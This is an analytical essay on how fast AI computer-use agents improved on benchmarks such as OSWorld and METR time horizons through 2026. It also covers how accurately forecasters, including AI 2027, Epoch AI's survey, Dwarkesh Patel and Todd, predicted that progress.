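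The two versions of OSWorld give a rough idea of how much agents have improved since. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, completed 43.9% of tasks with a median length of about two minutes. Claude Opus 5, available by August 2026, fully completed 44.3% of tasks with a median length of about 96 minutes, according to Snorkel AI. The success rates are almost the same, but the median task is about 48 times as long.

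A 48-fold increase in 15 months is about 5.6 doublings, or one every 80 days or so, which is close to METR's 89 days for software. The trend is weak because it rests on two points, and they were measured under different conditions. Students supplied the times for the short tasks and skilled users for the long ones, and the agents could take many more steps on the long tasks. Even so, the increase is too large for those differences to explain easily.

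By the same rough reasoning, Opus 5's time horizon for computer use is probably somewhat under 96 minutes, since it completes fewer than half of tasks around that length. Opus 4.5, an older model, had a time horizon of more than five hours on METR's software tasks. Part of the difference may come from OSWorld 2.0's strict scoring, in which one missed requirement out of 27 counts as failure. Since 2025, agents have probably improved about as fast at computer use as at software tasks, but they are still worse at computer use.

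### Where the gains came from

The results for Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet models don't fit the idea that cheaper tokens produced the higher scores, since we would then expect scores to rise as prices fell. Each test allowed 100 steps. The first three results come from the official tests and the last two from Anthropic.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Price per million tokens (input and output) |
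|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | $3 and $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | $3 and $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | $3 and $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised harness | 78.5% | $3 and $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, revised harness | 81.2% | $2 and $10 |

The score doubled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.6 while the price per token stayed the same. Better training is the most likely explanation, although the newer models may also have used more tokens at each step. The revised harness then seems to have added about 6 points, more than the upgrade from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 did.

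Open models make it easier to separate the effects of training and size, because their developers publish the number of parameters. On OSWorld-Pro, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters completed 10.2% of the tasks, and Qwen 3.8 with the same number completed 32.1%, at almost the same cost per task. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, completed 39.3%, while a Qwen 3.8 model with 125 billion completed 55.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method of training may matter more than size.

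Training takes a lot of computing, so cheaper computing could have helped indirectly by letting companies give their models more practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reviews the computer-use environments in the model's training data and lists computer use among the areas with the largest gains, but it doesn't give the cost of that training. The price of renting chips was rising in early 2026 while OSWorld scores climbed from the low 60s to about 80%. Newer chips did more work for the money, but companies were also spending more, and no published figures separate the effects of the two on the scores.

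Allowing more steps per task has helped some models much more than others. On OSWorld 2.0, Yutori lists Claude Opus 4.7's partial score as 20.3% at 150 steps, 39.8% at 300 and 49.1% at 500. GPT-5.5 gained less than three points between 150 and 300 steps, and nothing from the next 200. Extra successes from highly capable agents can also be very expensive. At launch, Opus 4.8 cost about $3,900 more than Opus 4.7 to run on 100 of these tasks and fully completed two or three more, or about $1,600 per extra success.

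Cheaper computing has done more to make existing skill affordable than to raise the highest scores. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% of the tasks at $9.56 each, and the much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.4% at 51 cents each. On a thousand such tasks, using Luna would save an employer about $9,000, with about four fewer tasks completed.

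## How well such trends have been forecast

An employer who waits for better agents instead of paying for an API now is relying on a forecast, as is anyone who makes the trend argument. Since early 2025, several people have made numerical forecasts, with dates, of how fast agents would improve, and many of those dates have passed.

### The forecasts in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues made the most specific forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario published on 3 April 2025 that describes how AI might automate AI research by 2027. It predicts in a footnote that agents will score 65% on OSWorld in "mid 2025". OpenAI's agent scored 38% at the time, and a typical skilled person scores 70%, according to the footnote. In the scenario, a leading company has an unreleased model that scores 80% in December 2025, and the public can use models that good by April 2026.

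*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) checked the first forecast in mid-July 2025 and found a best score of 45.2%, about 20 points below the prediction. The post suggests that events might take twice as long as in the scenario, which would delay self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that "mid 2025" meant the end of August, but mostly agreed that the results pointed to slightly slower progress.

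| Date | Score | Version of OSWorld | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 38.1% | Original | OpenAI's Operator |
| Mid-July 2025 | 45.2% | Original | Best agent at the time |
| 29 September 2025 | 61.4% | Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 October 2025 | 69.9% | Verified | Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten attempts |
| April 2026 | 80.4% | Verified | Holo3 |

*Checking in on AI-2027* calls the forecast "remarkably accurate", since the September result came one month late and about three points short. But Kokotajlo and colleagues were forecasting only five months ahead, so a month's delay means progress took about 20% longer than they expected. The October result would also have fallen short of 65% without a judge choosing among ten attempts.

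The test had also changed. The forecast was for the original OSWorld, and the later scores come from the corrected version. We don't know what Sonnet 4.5 would have scored on the original.

The April 2026 forecast came true on time, at least on the corrected test. However, Holo3 is a specialised model, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% in the company's own tests a month earlier. If progress had been half as fast as in the scenario, agents would not have reached 80% until April 2027.

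The same scenario was too optimistic about programming. It predicted that agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. GPT-5 scored 74.9% that August.

### What 421 forecasters expected

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

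| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

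The forecasters underestimated progress on OSWorld by about 6 or 13 percentage points, depending on which score is used. Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, the score Simular got by choosing among ten runs from two models.

The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were forecasting only a year ahead. This was partly because the starting figure was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling a more recent figure would still have given only about $19 billion. In the one question about public opinion, they overestimated concern about technology, expecting over three times as much as the polls found.

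### A bet about tax returns

A benchmark score is easy to check, but most people care more about whether an agent can do a particular job. In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, which jobs agents would soon be able to do.

Douglas answered "Totally" when asked whether, by May 2026, an agent could apply three effects to a photo in Photoshop, and again when asked about booking flights. He expected agents to fill in company expense reports reliably by the end of 2026. He argued mainly that computer use differs from programming only in being slightly harder to check automatically, which makes training harder. AI companies had also put programming first because it was more valuable. But he admitted that he had expected agents to be a little better at computer use by the time he made these forecasts.

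Both researchers were more cautious about tax returns. Douglas said it depended on whether someone at an AI company cared enough to train a model for the job. Bricken thought the work was "not that hard", but said the agent would need access to all of the person's accounts and somebody would have to "connect all the pipes".

A month later, Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, bet against them. He described their forecast as an agent that could do a person's taxes by the end of 2026, leaving out most of their caveats. He gave three reasons to expect slower progress:

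- An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each practice attempt takes a lot of computing. Processing screenshots adds to this.
- The internet supplied vast amounts of text for training language models, but there is no similar collection of recordings of people using computers.
- Even simple ideas take years to get working. Two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, the first model that OpenAI trained to reason at length.

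Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. The job included finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He compared AI's ability to use computers in 2025 to GPT-2, an early language model released four years before GPT-4.

His reasons were sensible, but they have not slowed progress as much as he expected. Companies dealt with the lack of recordings by building practice environments, as Yutori did for its small model. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that build environments for teaching models to use a browser or Excel. He took this as a sign that models still lacked a person's ability to learn on the job. The best official score on OSWorld-Verified nevertheless almost doubled between July 2025 and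 August 2026.

His bet is still open. The best agents now fully complete a little under half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. A week of tax work is about 25 times as long, and partly correct work is less acceptable in a tax filing than on a benchmark.

### Patel changes his mind

In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but rapid progress in mathematics was an especially important reason he changed his mind. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize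 problem in 88 hours.

Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models do best, because a computer can check whether a new training method works. Once AI can do that research as well as the best human researchers, he expects years of progress in one year, and then improvements in everything else.

His change of mind therefore doesn't come from seeing agents do office work well. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, he still considers models worse than people at almost everything. He observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. If he is right about automated research, his 2028 date for taxes may be too late, but if he is wrong, we can infer little from models' success in mathematics about when an agent will be able to track down a missing invoice.

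In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would keep improving AI research even if the supply of chips and real-world data stayed roughly fixed, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil put the chance of this producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that this process could continue for that long. His median date for full automation is 2040.

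Even so, Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Many of those games need faster reactions than an agent can manage with one screenshot every 13 seconds, so he is predicting a large improvement in something current agents do badly. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that a forecast about games had already failed by June. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and the newer Fable finished a remake in about 50 hours.

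Erdil's timeline also seems to have shortened. While he and Tamay Besiroglu were launching their company Mechanize, they gave Patel an interview whose first part is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". 2040 is only 14 years away, though human-level AI and full automation aren't quite the same thing.

### Who was too slow

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

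Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months. Anthropic made a much longer forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt this. Scaled to a forecast 22 months ahead, Todd's range would run from early 2027 to September 2030, which is too wide to be much help in planning.

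Todd found that forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but OpenAI's AI solved one in 2026.

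Forecasters also commonly underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. He also estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts.

These mistakes were related. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and task length at once, so a single wrong assumption about the pace may explain all ten wrong forecasts.

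Forecasts haven't always been wrong in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), a METR researcher found their own forecast too slow within about a month. On 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and the researcher expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, or 40 hours optimistically. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time. The researcher then guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured.

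### Where the errors come from

#### Scores that stop at 100%

One reader of the July 2025 post about AI 2027 plotted the SWE-bench Verified scores of four successive Claude models (33.4%, 49.0%, 62.3% and 72.7%). The scores rose by about 3.5 points a month, so the reader expected about 83% by the end of August. But progress slowed, and Epoch AI recorded only 80.9% at the end of the year.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the best official score on OSWorld rose from 43.9% to 80.4%, or about 4 points a month. At that rate it would have reached 97% in August and passed 100% in September, which is impossible. Extrapolating the odds, or successes per failure, is better. The odds rose from 0.78 to 4.1 in those nine months, and four more months of growth at the same percentage rate would give about 8.6, or a score of 90%. The actual score in August was 86.0%, though faulty tasks may have held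 it down.

Low scores lead to the opposite mistake, forecasting progress that is too slow. Todd made this mistake in his early forecasts by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He points out that it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

#### Tests that change

Researchers usually replace a test when models get too good at it, as they did with OSWorld, and scores start low again on the harder version. A 2025 forecast of "80% on OSWorld" could look correct or badly wrong, depending on which version somebody checks.

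METR's tasks have a similar problem. They can reliably measure only up to 16 hours, so they can't precisely score the researcher's forecast of 24 hours.

#### Trends with few points

The estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had an estimate of 5.3 hours. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no progress to a time horizon that doubled every three weeks. The examples of tasks that Opus 4.6 solved make it unlikely that there was no progress, but they don't show how fast the time horizon grew.

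Changing the set of tasks can also change the trend. When METR updated its tasks, its estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper even though no model had improved.

#### Scores mistaken for use

A perfect score on OSWorld would show that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer, as Epoch AI explains. It wouldn't show that employers use agents for those tasks. At the end of 2025, when the best OSWorld score was roughly level with a person's, people were using AI for help with 5.7% of work tasks, according to the figure Todd uses. Most forecasters had expected 4%, so they also underestimated use. But they were right that AI would have little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

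Revenue is a better measure of use than benchmark scores, because customers don't usually pay for a high score alone. But AI companies also earn money from chatbots and programming tools, so we can't tell from their revenue how many clerks let an agent fill in forms.

### Extrapolating to a week of work

Suppose that agents can now complete one-hour computer tasks half the time. When will they be able to do the same with a 40-hour job, such as Patel's taxes? The time horizon has to double log₂(40) = 5.3 times. Multiplying that by the doubling time gives the wait:

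| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Wait | Date, starting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | METR's software tasks, models since 2024 | 16 months | December 2027 |
| 4.3 months | METR's software tasks, models since 2023 | 23 months | July 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's first estimate, 2019 to 2025 | 37 months | September 2029 |

Patel's 2028 date falls between the fastest and slowest estimates. The estimates vary by 21 months depending on the trend chosen, while starting from a 90-minute time horizon instead of one hour brings the middle estimate forward by only two or three months. All three dates assume that computer use keeps pace with software, and they are based on a success rate of only 50%, which is too low for work such as filing tax returns.

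The same kind of calculation works for prices. If the price at fixed performance falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold cut takes

12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(*r*) months

If prices fall fivefold a year, a tenfold drop would take about 17 months. It would take only 4 months at the 900-fold annual rate that Epoch AI measured on one test, and about 44 months at the slower rate that Du found among the cheapest models, whose prices halved every 1.1 years. Prices could therefore reach that level next spring or in the summer of 2030, so an employer first needs to know which rate applies to the work in question.

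### What the trends can't date

Both calculations need a current level, a target and a rate of change. Permission has none of these. If a hotel's head office forbids agents this year, there is no way to measure how close it is to allowing them next year. Extrapolating from the rulings in the Amazon case wouldn't predict the next court's decision either.

Patel's taxes show how this affects a forecast. Even if an agent reaches a 40-hour time horizon in July 2028, it will still have to collect receipts from shops that may block agents, log in to a bank that sends a code to Patel's phone, and submit the return through a website whose owner may not accept agents. If one shop refuses, the agent can't finish the job alone, although Patel could download that receipt himself. Bricken made this point in 2025 when he said that somebody would have to connect the pipes.

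People can still use judgement to forecast whether agents will be given permission, for example by asking how often courts reverse such rulings, what a shop would lose by refusing agents, or whether an insurer has started to cover agents' mistakes. But the forecasts that Todd and Epoch AI scored were mainly about capability, revenue and economic effects, and none of those described here covered whether a website would admit agents or an employer would give them a password. On the closest question, about public concern over technology, forecasters expected too much change.

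The record favours the trend argument on skill and price. In August 2025, the Andreessen Horowitz essay predicted that agents would become substantially better and cheaper by February 2027 at the latest, and they did so months before that date. Predicting that agents will still struggle to fill in forms in three years means making the kind of forecast that has recently failed most often. But being right about OSWorld doesn't show that a forecaster can predict what legal action Amazon will take. An employer planning for 2028 can use the trends to estimate what an agent will be able to do, but would need to ask the owners of the accounts the agent needs whether they will allow it access.
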